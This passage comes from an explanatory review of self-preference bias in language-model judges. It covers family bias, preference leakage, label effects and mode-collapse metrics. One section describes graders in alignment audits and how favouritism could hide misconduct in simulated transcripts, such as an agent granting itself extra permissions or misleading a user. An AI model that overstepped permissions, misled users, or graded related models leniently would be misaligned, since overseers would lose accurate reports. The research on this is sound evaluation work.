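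How well a model wrote did not predict how neutral it was as a judge. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 0.024, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2, a model of the same size, had a bias of 0.226, so a low bias in one version may not carry over to the next. The breakdown by task type is not reliable enough to use, because two tables give different figures for the same judges. For example, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 0.86 on text generation in one table and 0.336 in the other, and its overall bias was 0.124.

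### Human ratings as the yardstick

Human raters avoid the worry that the markers are themselves language models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models, a mixture of question answering and summarisation. Three trained annotators rated each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities, including completeness, logical correctness and faithfulness to the source. The nine models then graded all the answers with the same instructions. A regression splits each judge's score into parts:

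judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for its own answer + bonus for its family + effect of the quality graded + noise

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave their own answers a bonus, while two older Claude models gave theirs almost none. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, most of all on faithfulness, where the human raters saw little difference between models. GPT and Claude judges also raised the scores of other models from their own developer, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. This family bonus excludes the judge's own answers, so it is measured separately from self-preference.

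The bonuses are small, around 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02. Most judges favoured themselves more in open-ended question answering than in summarisation. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bonus was unusually high on logical correctness, which one might have expected to depend least on taste.

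Noise in the human ratings probably inflates some of these estimates. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, so much of that agreement could arise by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement averaged only 0.28 out of a possible 1. When human scores track quality only loosely, the regression removes only part of a strong model's real advantage, and the rest inflates its estimated self-bonus. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, but they got similar results when they replaced the human scores with ratings from judges in other model families, and when they controlled for length. Leaving out answers from the two weakest models made the self-bonuses slightly smaller, but those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained statistically significant.

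### Family bias in a crossed panel

Family bias should be tested separately because a developer who avoids letting a model grade itself may still use a model from the same family as the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, built a panel from four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied answers and a judge, but no judge graded its own answers. Every judge compared every pair of families on every prompt in both orders, which gives 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the verdict changed with the order. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers.

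Awuni and colleagues compare how different judges treat the same family's answers. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading, because a family that writes better answers gets more support from every judge, including its own. The table gives both calculations. Each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2 by design, which determines the third column. Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

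| Family | Support from its own family's judge | That judge's support for the other families | Difference within the judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

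Compared with other judges' assessments of the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges both favored their own families by 7.6 points. The average over the four families is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi perfectly fair if each judge's assessments of its own family are compared only with its assessments of other families. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest, and the difference measured this way follows the strength of the answers almost exactly (a correlation of 0.95).

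A lift of this kind means that the family's judge favors the family's answers more than the other judges do. That preference could be correct, since the Yi judge might detect merits in Yi's answers that the others miss. To check, two annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to the analysis left the family effect essentially unchanged. This is some evidence that the effect reflects bias rather than quality, though the annotators' agreement was only moderate and the panel matched their joint verdicts just 57% of the time. The effect shrinks by more than half when the analysis controls for how predictable each answer is to the judge.

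The 6.7-point lift may understate the preference, because pairs in which the verdict changed with the order of the responses count as ties, which hides any preference for the family. This happened in 55% of pairs overall and 79% of the Gemma judge's pairs. Among pairs with a steady verdict, the lift was 21 points, but those pairs are a selected group, with many more from the Qwen judge than from Gemma, so Awuni and colleagues are right not to treat 21 as a better estimate. The lift was 6.6 points when the smaller model from each family judged a subset of the prompts at full numerical precision, and 3.9 points on prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests.

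For scale, 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of one AlpacaEval leaderboard. The 6.7 points and the gaps measure different things, so the comparison shows only that leaderboards often rank models on smaller margins. Awuni and colleagues also report that a panel in which one judge shares a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from a family-balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of that difference may not be favouritism, since a panel of only the Gemma judge differed from the balanced one in 58% of comparisons, largely because that judge kept choosing whichever answer came first.

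### Yes-or-no criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested whether rubrics leave less room for favouritism than a choice between two answers does, using twelve models as both writers and judges. For IFEval, a program had already determined whether each instruction was followed. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was a test that the judged program either passes or fails. For HealthBench, the medical benchmark, people wrote the criteria, and the reference verdict was the majority verdict of five judges.

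For six of the judges, the table gives the ratio of leniency towards their own failures to leniency towards other families' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
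| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of those ratios, for Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B, were statistically distinguishable from 1. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53, which is wide because GPT-5 fails so few of the instructions. The evidence is firmer on LiveCodeBench, where eight of the twelve ratios were clearly above 1. On HealthBench, six were clearly above 1 and four were clearly below.

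GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 is high partly because its denominator is small. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the criteria on LiveCodeBench, so it seldom passed a failing program by another developer's model. Strong models may also fail in subtler ways that are harder to detect. Pombal and colleagues address this by sorting programs according to how often all twelve judges got them right. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.13, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.84, so the difficulty of the programs could explain much of the effect for that judge.

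GPT-oss-120B was also more lenient towards the other OpenAI model, GPT-5, than towards itself (8.95 against 5.97). Simple favouritism for its own text would predict the reverse. GPT-5's mistakes are probably harder to spot, and a shared background may make them harder still for another OpenAI model to spot. Family ratios were generally similar to the ratios for a judge's own answers, and GPT-5's family ratio was 11.91.

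On HealthBench, which is scored out of 100, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points and the small Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9, after allowing for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 led the next model by about 8 points on the reference verdicts, so its bias did not decide first place. A bias of that size could easily have decided the order of Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B, which were 2 points apart. The Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with those of other model families.

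The medical ratios depend on the comparison group and the makeup of the reference panel. When the comparison included only models of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 and Qwen3-235B's from 1.12 to 0.95. When Pombal and colleagues removed OpenAI's model from the reference panel, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and about referring patients to emergency care than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that describe a fault, and comparatively weak on criteria about following instructions.

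In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked whether proposed answers to questions about medical images were correct. The paper reports that they accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and that on average this preference was stronger when the answer was wrong, which is when it does the most harm. A model that misreads an image when it answers may misread it again when it checks. A general preference for its own text would not produce this difference between right and wrong answers.

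### Judges that taught the model they are grading

A judge can favour another developer's model because that model learned from the judge's own text. Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers that an older one wrote, and the student picks up some of the older model's habits. The student then benefits when the older model or a relative acts as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this a form of contamination, and they found a bias towards related students across several models and benchmarks. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the data: the two may be the same model, one may inherit from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

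Tülu 3 is an ordinary case of this. Some of its supervised training examples came from GPT-4o, so anyone who uses GPT-4o to grade it is using a judge to grade a model trained partly on the judge's own outputs, even though the two models have different names and developers. Li and colleagues consider this bias harder to detect than previously known ones. An evaluator can exclude models from the judge's own family by checking who made each model, but can exclude models trained on the judge's outputs only if their developers disclose where the training data came from.

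Leakage can also distort the measurements above, which all compare how a judge treats its own or its family's answers with how it treats those of supposedly unrelated models. If some of those models learned from the judge's text, the judge favours them too, though less, and the measured difference is too small.

### Where the bias is weak or absent

If models favor their own writing, they should tend to reject corrections to it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this with drafts that broke an IFEval instruction. Each draft was paired with a small edit that, according to IFEval's checking program, fixed the fault without breaking anything else. The model that had written the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, with the real history of writing it still in context. A model from another family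 made the same decision in a fresh conversation.

Across 85 such comparisons, with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B as authors, the authors rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the fresh models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). The authors were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept a correction. In an earlier run with two of the models and 27 drafts, authors and fresh models accepted the same share, 84%.

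Guey and Bougault caution that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, but their interval rules out more than about 3 points of extra reluctance among authors, which is the direction that matters here. The choice of comparison models is a bigger problem. Authors' rejection rates were nearly the same in all four families, between 13.7% and 17.5%, while the fresh models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Llama's gap of −28 points therefore mostly reflects the strict models that reviewed its drafts, and strict reviewers could also hide a real reluctance in the pooled figure. Having every other family review every draft would fix this.

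Authors gave a reason for each of the 39 rejections. In 38 cases they cited a flaw in the edit, such as a broken rhyme scheme in a limerick, and in one they said they preferred the original. But a stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a decision, and a biased author could find flaws more easily in edits to its own work.

A judge might also favour models that share its character, meaning the dispositions and values that developers train into it. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising which character had written a story when the writer came from their own family. So training can change a judge's standards without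 making it noticeably favour itself, and a test for self-preference would miss that change.

### Why the studies disagree

The task accounts for a good part of the disagreement. Pombal and colleagues kept the judges and the ratio the same across their benchmarks, yet Llama 4 Maverick judged its own failures leniently in programming but judged itself harshly in medicine. The contrast is sharper for Llama 3.3 70B. On MMLU, it chose its own losing answers 23 points more often than other models' in the controlled test by Roytburg and colleagues, while on the open-ended pairs of Yang and colleagues it had a bias of −0.151. On a multiple-choice question, a judge's own wrong answer comes with an argument that the same model has already accepted. An AlpacaEval question about how to clean a showerhead involves much less argument, and taste has more influence on the judgment.

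Self-preference also depends on the judging format. When Pombal and colleagues applied several formats to the same IFEval answers, it was markedly stronger in direct comparisons between two answers than in rubric verdicts or single scores. They suggest that seeing a rival answer makes it easier for a judge to recognize its own. The revision experiment had no rival answer, only an edit that left most of the author's draft in place, so its null result is compatible with a real bias in direct comparisons.

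Removing the prose removes most of the effect in at least one case. When Chae and colleagues had models select story elements from a list instead of writing, they found an average bonus near zero for recent models. LongCat's 0.307 comes from full answers, with their habitual wording and layout. But prose does not always produce a large bias, since Garg used complete stories and found only a slight preference.

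The studies still conflict on the direction of the bias. All four families in Awuni and colleagues' panel favoured their own answers, while nine of the 20 judges in Yang and colleagues' equal-quality test favoured others'. Both findings can be true because the studies use different baselines. Awuni and colleagues test whether a judge rates its own family's answers more favourably than other judges do. Yang and colleagues test whether a judge chooses its own answers more often than expected if GPT-5-Chat and Gemini had marked them correctly. Suppose those two slightly overrate Llama's answers and every other judge rates them lower than they do. A Llama judge that rejects them would then score below zero, even if it rejects them less often than the other judges do. LongCat's high score could likewise arise because most judges would choose its answers. The other 19 judges' votes on the same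 pairs would show whether the score comes from LongCat's judging or from its answers.

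## Why a judge favours its own text: recognition, familiarity or a label

In most of the tests so far, nobody told the judge who wrote the answers, so any preference for its own answer must have come from something in the text. There are three main explanations. The judge may favour its own writing because it recognises it. It may favour any text it finds easy to predict, which its own text usually is. Or it may agree with its own answer, since a judge that would give the same wrong answer again will tend to think that answer is right. When a prompt names the author, the name alone may also change the score.

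These explanations lead to different predictions. If recognition is responsible, disguising the judge's own answer should weaken the bias. If familiarity is responsible, the judge should favour another model's text just as much when it finds that text equally predictable. If agreement is responsible, the judge should favour any answer that reaches its own conclusion, whatever the wording. If labels matter, the same text should score differently under different names.

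### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested self-recognition on news summaries. They took 1,000 articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised the same articles. Each model then saw an article with two unlabelled summaries, one of them its own. In separate prompts, it had to choose the better summary and identify the one it had written. Its score on each task is the probability it gave to its own summary, averaged over both orderings of the pair.

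GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those written by people, but not from those written by the two GPT models. Recognition also depended on having another summary for comparison. When the models saw one summary at a time, GPT-4 rarely said it had written the summary, even when it had, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to say they had written every one.

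All three models favoured their own summaries in the paired test. The experiment had no human ratings to show whether this preference was justified, but the scores provide an indirect check. If GPT-4 gave its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 agreed about their quality, GPT-3.5 would give its own summaries 0.3, and the two scores would add up to 1. The real scores added up to more than 1, so at least one of the two models must have been overrating its own summaries.

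Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition causes the preference by changing how well the models could recognise their own summaries. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, with labels showing which summary the model had written. Accuracy rose above 90%. The better a trained model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training on one collection of articles had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

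This falls short of proving causation, because the training changed more than recognition. Some runs damaged the models so badly that they wrote summaries containing only the characters "1" and "2", the permitted answers in training. The prompts about authorship and quality share much of their wording, so a model that has just learned to answer "1" or "2" according to authorship may keep doing so when asked about quality. In that case the training would have created the link between recognition and preference. Training also made the models more confident in general. Both scores measure confidence, so both would rise for a model that already leaned towards its own summary on both questions.

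Panickssery and colleagues ran a control for side effects like these. They trained the same models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and also to answer "1" every time or at random. The resulting models fell on the same line as the others. They take this as evidence that the link doesn't depend on recognition training, but a common factor, such as confidence, could produce the same result if it moved both scores whatever the training task. They more convincingly ruled out the possibility that training had improved the models' writing, which might have given the models good reason to prefer it. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before training.

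The correlations for individual pairs of summaries don't show that recognition causes self-preference either. Before any training, Llama 2's confidence that it had written a summary correlated with its confidence that the summary was better at 0.73 on XSUM, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5. Yet Llama 2 was the model that could barely recognise its own summaries, so the two kinds of confidence can be correlated without much recognition.

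Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support but do not prove the claim that a model favours its own text because it recognises it. Proof, they say, would need tools for inspecting how a model reaches its verdict. The evidence for the preference itself is also weaker than it appeared, since GPT-4 showed no excess preference for its own summaries when Roytburg and colleagues re-ran the tests with substitute answers.

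### Familiarity

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text with low perplexity, and so favour their own because it is the most predictable text they see. They had eight models from Chatbot Arena judge the response pairs in 33,000 of its conversations, which humans had already voted on.

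Their measure of self-preference compares two rates:

bias = share of cases in which the judge chose its own answer when people preferred it − share of cases in which the judge chose the other answer when people preferred that one

GPT-4 had the highest bias. It agreed with people in 94.5% of the 1,960 comparisons where they preferred its answer, but in 42.5% of the 278 where they preferred the other answer, a difference of 0.520.

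A fair judge could also score high on this measure if it writes much better answers than its opponents. Suppose a model's answer is better in 95% of comparisons, and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. Voters will then prefer the other answer in 14% of comparisons, and they will be wrong in about two thirds of those. If the model judges perfectly, it will agree with voters in 99% of the comparisons where they preferred its own answer but only 32% of those where they preferred the other, so its measured bias will be 0.67. GPT-4 won 88% of its comparisons, so much of its 0.520 may come from voters' mistakes.

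For each pair of answers, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the judge. They sorted the pairs by this difference and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each answer. Four of the six judges they could analyse, including two versions of Vicuna, favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which they added later, also favoured predictable text more than people did.

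This result counts against recognition, which predicts an extra advantage for the judge's own answers. But perplexities were unavailable for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the study did not test the familiarity explanation on the judge with the largest bias. One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured predictable text more than people did, yet underrated its own answers on the main measure. Favouring predictable text therefore does not always produce self-preference.

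In newer work, Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability that each judge in their four-family panel gave to the tokens in the first 400 characters of every answer. No judge graded its own answers, so recognition of its own text could not have affected the grades. The average token had a probability of about 0.50 (a perplexity of 2) when the answer came from the judge's own family and about 0.25 (a perplexity of 4) when it came from another.

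They then added this likelihood advantage to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even contest, an answer from the judge's family would have about a 57% chance of winning with the first coefficient and about 53% with the second. The remaining effect is still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

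The regression does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of family bias, because, as Awuni and colleagues point out, coefficients in this type of regression can change merely because another predictor enters the model. The judge and its relatives may also share training data that makes the judge both find certain answers more predictable and prefer them. On the other hand, 400 characters is a short sample of a long answer, so some of the remaining effect could be familiarity that the sample missed. A better test would change how predictable a text is without changing its quality.

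### Changing a few words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, came close to running such a test. They took questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words and four options per question. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. Five models then judged pairs of these responses in which exactly one answer was right. Mahbub and Feng dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the two responses.

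The stronger judges were more accurate overall but unusually poor at spotting their own mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73% against the other models, when its true win rate was 66%. On questions that a judge had answered wrongly, recognising an answer as its own correlated with preferring it, at 0.63.

Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers and chose their own wrong answers less often. People who compared 500 answers before and after the swaps found no difference in quality, so a drop in quality probably doesn't explain the result. The same swaps also had much less effect on judges when neither answer was their own.

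The table gives the results for four judges that Mahbub and Feng added to the original five. The middle column is the share of correct verdicts when the judge's own answer was wrong, and the last is the share of comparisons in which the judge identified its own answer.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, before and after the swap | Own answer identified, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
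| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time after the swap, so it removed only a small part of the problem. Nor did the judges improve in proportion to how much recognition they lost. Mistral-Small improved most, although it had almost never identified its own answers before the swap. Four judges are too few to decide between the explanations, but the pattern fits familiarity at least as well as recognition. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of small edits from methods for detecting machine-written text, which work because such edits make a text noticeably less predictable to the model that wrote it. The swap therefore reduces both recognition and familiarity, so its success cannot show which of them matters.

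A similar test on Python exercises produced the same mismatch. Another model rewrote the judge's programs in a different style without changing what they did. When Llama 3.3 70B judged its own faulty program against a correct one by GPT-3.5, it gave the correct verdict 22.7% of the time before the rewriting and 54.5% after. Its recognition of its own programs rose only from 13.6% to 14.3%. The percentages suggest that this comparison used only a couple of dozen programs.

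Weakening a judge's preference for its own answers also makes it less accurate when those answers are right. Across all the reading questions on which only one answer was right, six of the nine judges became more accurate after the swap, but DeepSeek-V3, which had one of the clearest biases, became 2.8 points less accurate.

### Agreeing with one's own answer

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The bias grew, and the judges became better at identifying which answer had originally been theirs. Recognition and familiarity both predict that the bias will shrink. If style drives the bias, removing every difference in style should also reduce it more than changing two words.

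Mahbub and Feng explain this by shared belief. A paraphrase changes an answer's wording but not the option it chooses. When the judge has answered B and the other model has answered C, that choice is the main difference left between the two texts, and the judge still favours B. A reader commenting on a forum summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* had suggested the same mechanism, in which a judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the result with the answer it is grading. Two runs of one model are likely to agree, so the judge can favour its own answer without recognising it.

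The same mechanism can produce what looks like recognition. A judge asked which answer it wrote can pick the one it would have chosen, which is also the one it believes is right. Belief alone would then make recognition and preference correlate, so on questions like these the correlation of 0.63 does not show that recognising an answer leads a judge to prefer it.

Lower quality could account for some of the increase after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing changes much more of an answer than swapping in two synonyms does, and it may have made the other model's explanation worse. The human raters checked only the synonym swaps.

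Another experiment tested whether style or belief had more influence on a judge. The judge saw its original choice with the other model's explanation, and the other model's correct choice with its own explanation. The three stronger judges, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Llama 4 models, moved towards the correct option when it came with their own explanation. The two weaker ones tended to stay with their original option. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong models give more weight to their own style. But strong models also write better explanations, and a good argument for the correct option should persuade a judge whoever wrote it.

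Agreement does not fully explain self-preference either. Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' own wrong answers with substitutes from other models that made the same mistake, and some judges still favoured their own. In their re-run of the QuALITY test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own losing answers 6 to 8 points more often than the substitutes against each of four opponents. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B chose their own less often than the substitutes.

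A judge shares the beliefs behind its own answers, and without an answer key it has to rely on those beliefs, which limits how much of the bias can be removed. Mahbub and Feng therefore consider complete removal impossible. They suggest trying to keep the judge from relying too heavily on its prior belief when the other answer gives it reasons to reconsider.

### What a label does

The experiments above hid the author. Chae and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt names an author, using the story elements that their ten models had picked from a fixed list. Each model's selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Yet judges showed no reliable average preference for their own selections when they graded them blind. Either they couldn't detect the differences or the differences didn't affect their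 scores.

For the label test, Chae and colleagues assembled 40 pairs of selections for each judge, one by the judge itself and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind test. The judge then graded every selection again, one at a time, sometimes labelled "your own selection" and sometimes "another language model", with half the labels false.

On the seven-point scale, selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on their true source, and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by about 0.4 points on average. Compared with the blind scores, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them. The true source made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence about recognition, because the judge had already scored the two selections in each pair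 alike.

Chae and colleagues deliberately chose labels for this experiment that name no particular model. They cite earlier work in which the name Claude raised the scores that judges from several companies gave to a text, and the name Gemini lowered them. A Claude judge that gives higher marks to text labelled "Claude" may be responding to the name's reputation, as other companies' judges did. Panickssery and colleagues had a similar result in 2024. When they put false labels on the XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the CNN summaries or with Llama 2 as the judge.

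Anthropic has tested for label effects in safety grading. It uses Claude models to grade transcripts in its alignment audits, and a Claude grader that was too lenient with other Claude models could miss misconduct. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the test. A small Claude model carried out simulated tasks and in some of them behaved unacceptably, for example by giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Each grader scored how safe the behaviour was, using a prompt that attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model. The difference between the two scores was the measure of favouritism.

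Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts with the Claude label, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. An earlier version of Mythos Preview showed a preference of less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

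These effects are much smaller than the ones Chae and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the material is different. Whether an agent gave itself permissions it shouldn't have is fairly definite, while the originality of a set of story elements is a matter of taste, so a label has more room to influence the originality score.

A small label effect doesn't rule out other kinds of self-preference, because the test holds the text constant. Suppose a grader gives a transcript 7.1 when the prompt attributes it to Claude and 7.0 when the prompt attributes it to another model. The label effect is 0.1. If the grader also scores transcripts in a familiar style a full point too high, that point is in both scores and doesn't change the difference. Anthropic used transcripts from a model that was not among the graders so that no grader could recognise its own work.

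Anthropic acknowledges the remaining risk elsewhere in the same card, where Claude Opus 4.6 graded how well Claude models followed Anthropic's written principles. It warns that a model may score well only because it reasons about situations as its grader does. Changing the label would not reveal this effect, because it comes from agreement between the model and its grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, treats "self-recognition bias" as a separate topic under honesty.

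The 0.4-point label effect that Chae and colleagues found cannot explain why a judge favours its own answers on a benchmark that hides the models' names. A label effect matters when the judge learns or infers who wrote the text, for example because a model gives its own name in the transcript.

### A stranger's text that reads like the judge's own

Suppose another model writes an answer that reads exactly like the judge's own work, and the judge prefers it to an equally good answer in a different style. By the usual definition this isn't self-preference, because the judge didn't write the answer. Roytburg and colleagues' control would count it as evidence against self-preference, because the judge treats the other model's answer just as it treats its own.

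A judge that doesn't know who wrote a text can assess only the text itself, so it must give a perfect imitation of its writing any advantage it gives its own. In a blind test, then, authorship can affect the verdict only through features of the text. If every judge likes those features, the preference is a common taste. It is a bias if this judge likes them more than other judges do, because the text is familiar to it or states what it already believes, and the same bias then favours another author's text that shares those features.

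It is therefore more accurate to say that such a judge favours text like its own. The judge's own text is the most common example, but Li and colleagues also found a bias of this kind towards models trained on a judge's output.

Authorship has an effect of its own only when the prompt names an author. The results of Chae and colleagues suggest that the stranger's answer would score higher still if the prompt said the judge had written it.

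## What mode collapse means and how much tuned models show

In mode collapse, a model concentrates on a few of many equally good answers. This is easy to miss in ordinary use, because a model that says "oak" whenever anyone asks for the name of a tree gives every user a correct answer. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short entry on the writer Gwern's website, suggests that this is why the problem persists. Tuning often improves the default answer, which every user sees, while the loss of variety shows only across many outputs.

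### What the definition leaves out

When a question has only one right answer, such as "What is 2 + 3?", a model that always gives that answer has not collapsed. Anyone who measures mode collapse therefore has to decide which answers are good, and many disputes about the evidence depend on that decision.

Repeating a phrase within one answer is a separate fault from mode collapse, since a model could write a fluent story with no repetition and still tell everyone the same story.

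Mode collapse is also separate from homogeneity across models, in which different models give nearly the same answers. If one model always says "mango" when asked to name a fruit and another always says "fig", both have collapsed but they don't agree. If ten models each spread their answers evenly over the same twenty fruits, none has collapsed, even though they all answer in the same way.

The similar term "model collapse" usually refers to the decay of models trained on text that earlier models wrote. Over repeated rounds of training, rare kinds of text disappear first. Mode collapse is a lack of variety in a single model's answers, whatever the cause.

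### Where the term comes from

A mode is a peak in a distribution. Researchers first used the term "mode collapse" for image generators called generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network can succeed by making a few convincing images repeatedly, which misses most of the variety in the real ones.

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) applied the term to tuned language models after comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with its base model, davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model kept replying that there was no one answer to the question, and often gave the next token a probability above 99%, while the base model's replies varied widely. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42,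 while text-davinci-002 heavily favored 97.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled, hardly changed the answers about bugs at 1.4, and at 1.9 the answers soon broke down into nonsense. When janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of an answer, the model usually returned to the same ending. These are hand-picked examples from one model, and janus noted that other prompts got varied answers.

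The post originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and named it in the title. janus later added a correction at the top, because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports OpenAI's account that it trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, a supervised method that uses highly rated samples, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* adds that the effect was stronger in the supervised model than under RLHF, and that some RLHF models gave more varied output than base models. The post's observations still stand, but as evidence about tuning in general rather than about reinforcement learning.

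### Counting different answers

Suppose a model answers the same question 16 times. If the answers are single words, one can count how many match exactly. The number of distinct answers is a poor summary, though, because it is 2 whether the answers split 8 and 8 or 15 and 1. The effective number of answers takes the shares into account:

effective number = e^(−sum of p × ln p)

where p is the share of each distinct answer and the exponent is the Shannon entropy. For an 8–8 split both shares are 0.5, the entropy is 0.693, and the effective number is 2.0. For a 15–1 split the shares are 0.9375 and 0.0625, the entropy is 0.061 + 0.173 = 0.234, and the effective number is about 1.26. The second model offers little more choice than one that always gives the same answer.

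An alternative uses the probability that two independently drawn answers are the same, which is the sum of the squared shares. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) call this the collision probability in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Its inverse is also an effective number. The two effective numbers differ most when one answer dominates and many others are rare, as in the last row of this table.

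| Split of 16 answers | Distinct answers | Chance that two match | Effective number (entropy) | Effective number (inverse of the chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 and 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 9, and seven answers once each | 8 | 0.34 | 4.65 | 2.91 |

Longer answers almost never match word for word, so researchers measure how similar they are. The simplest measures are based on word overlap, for instance the number of distinct sequences of one to five words across all the answers. Others use sentence embeddings, in which a model turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is then usually a number between 0 and 1.

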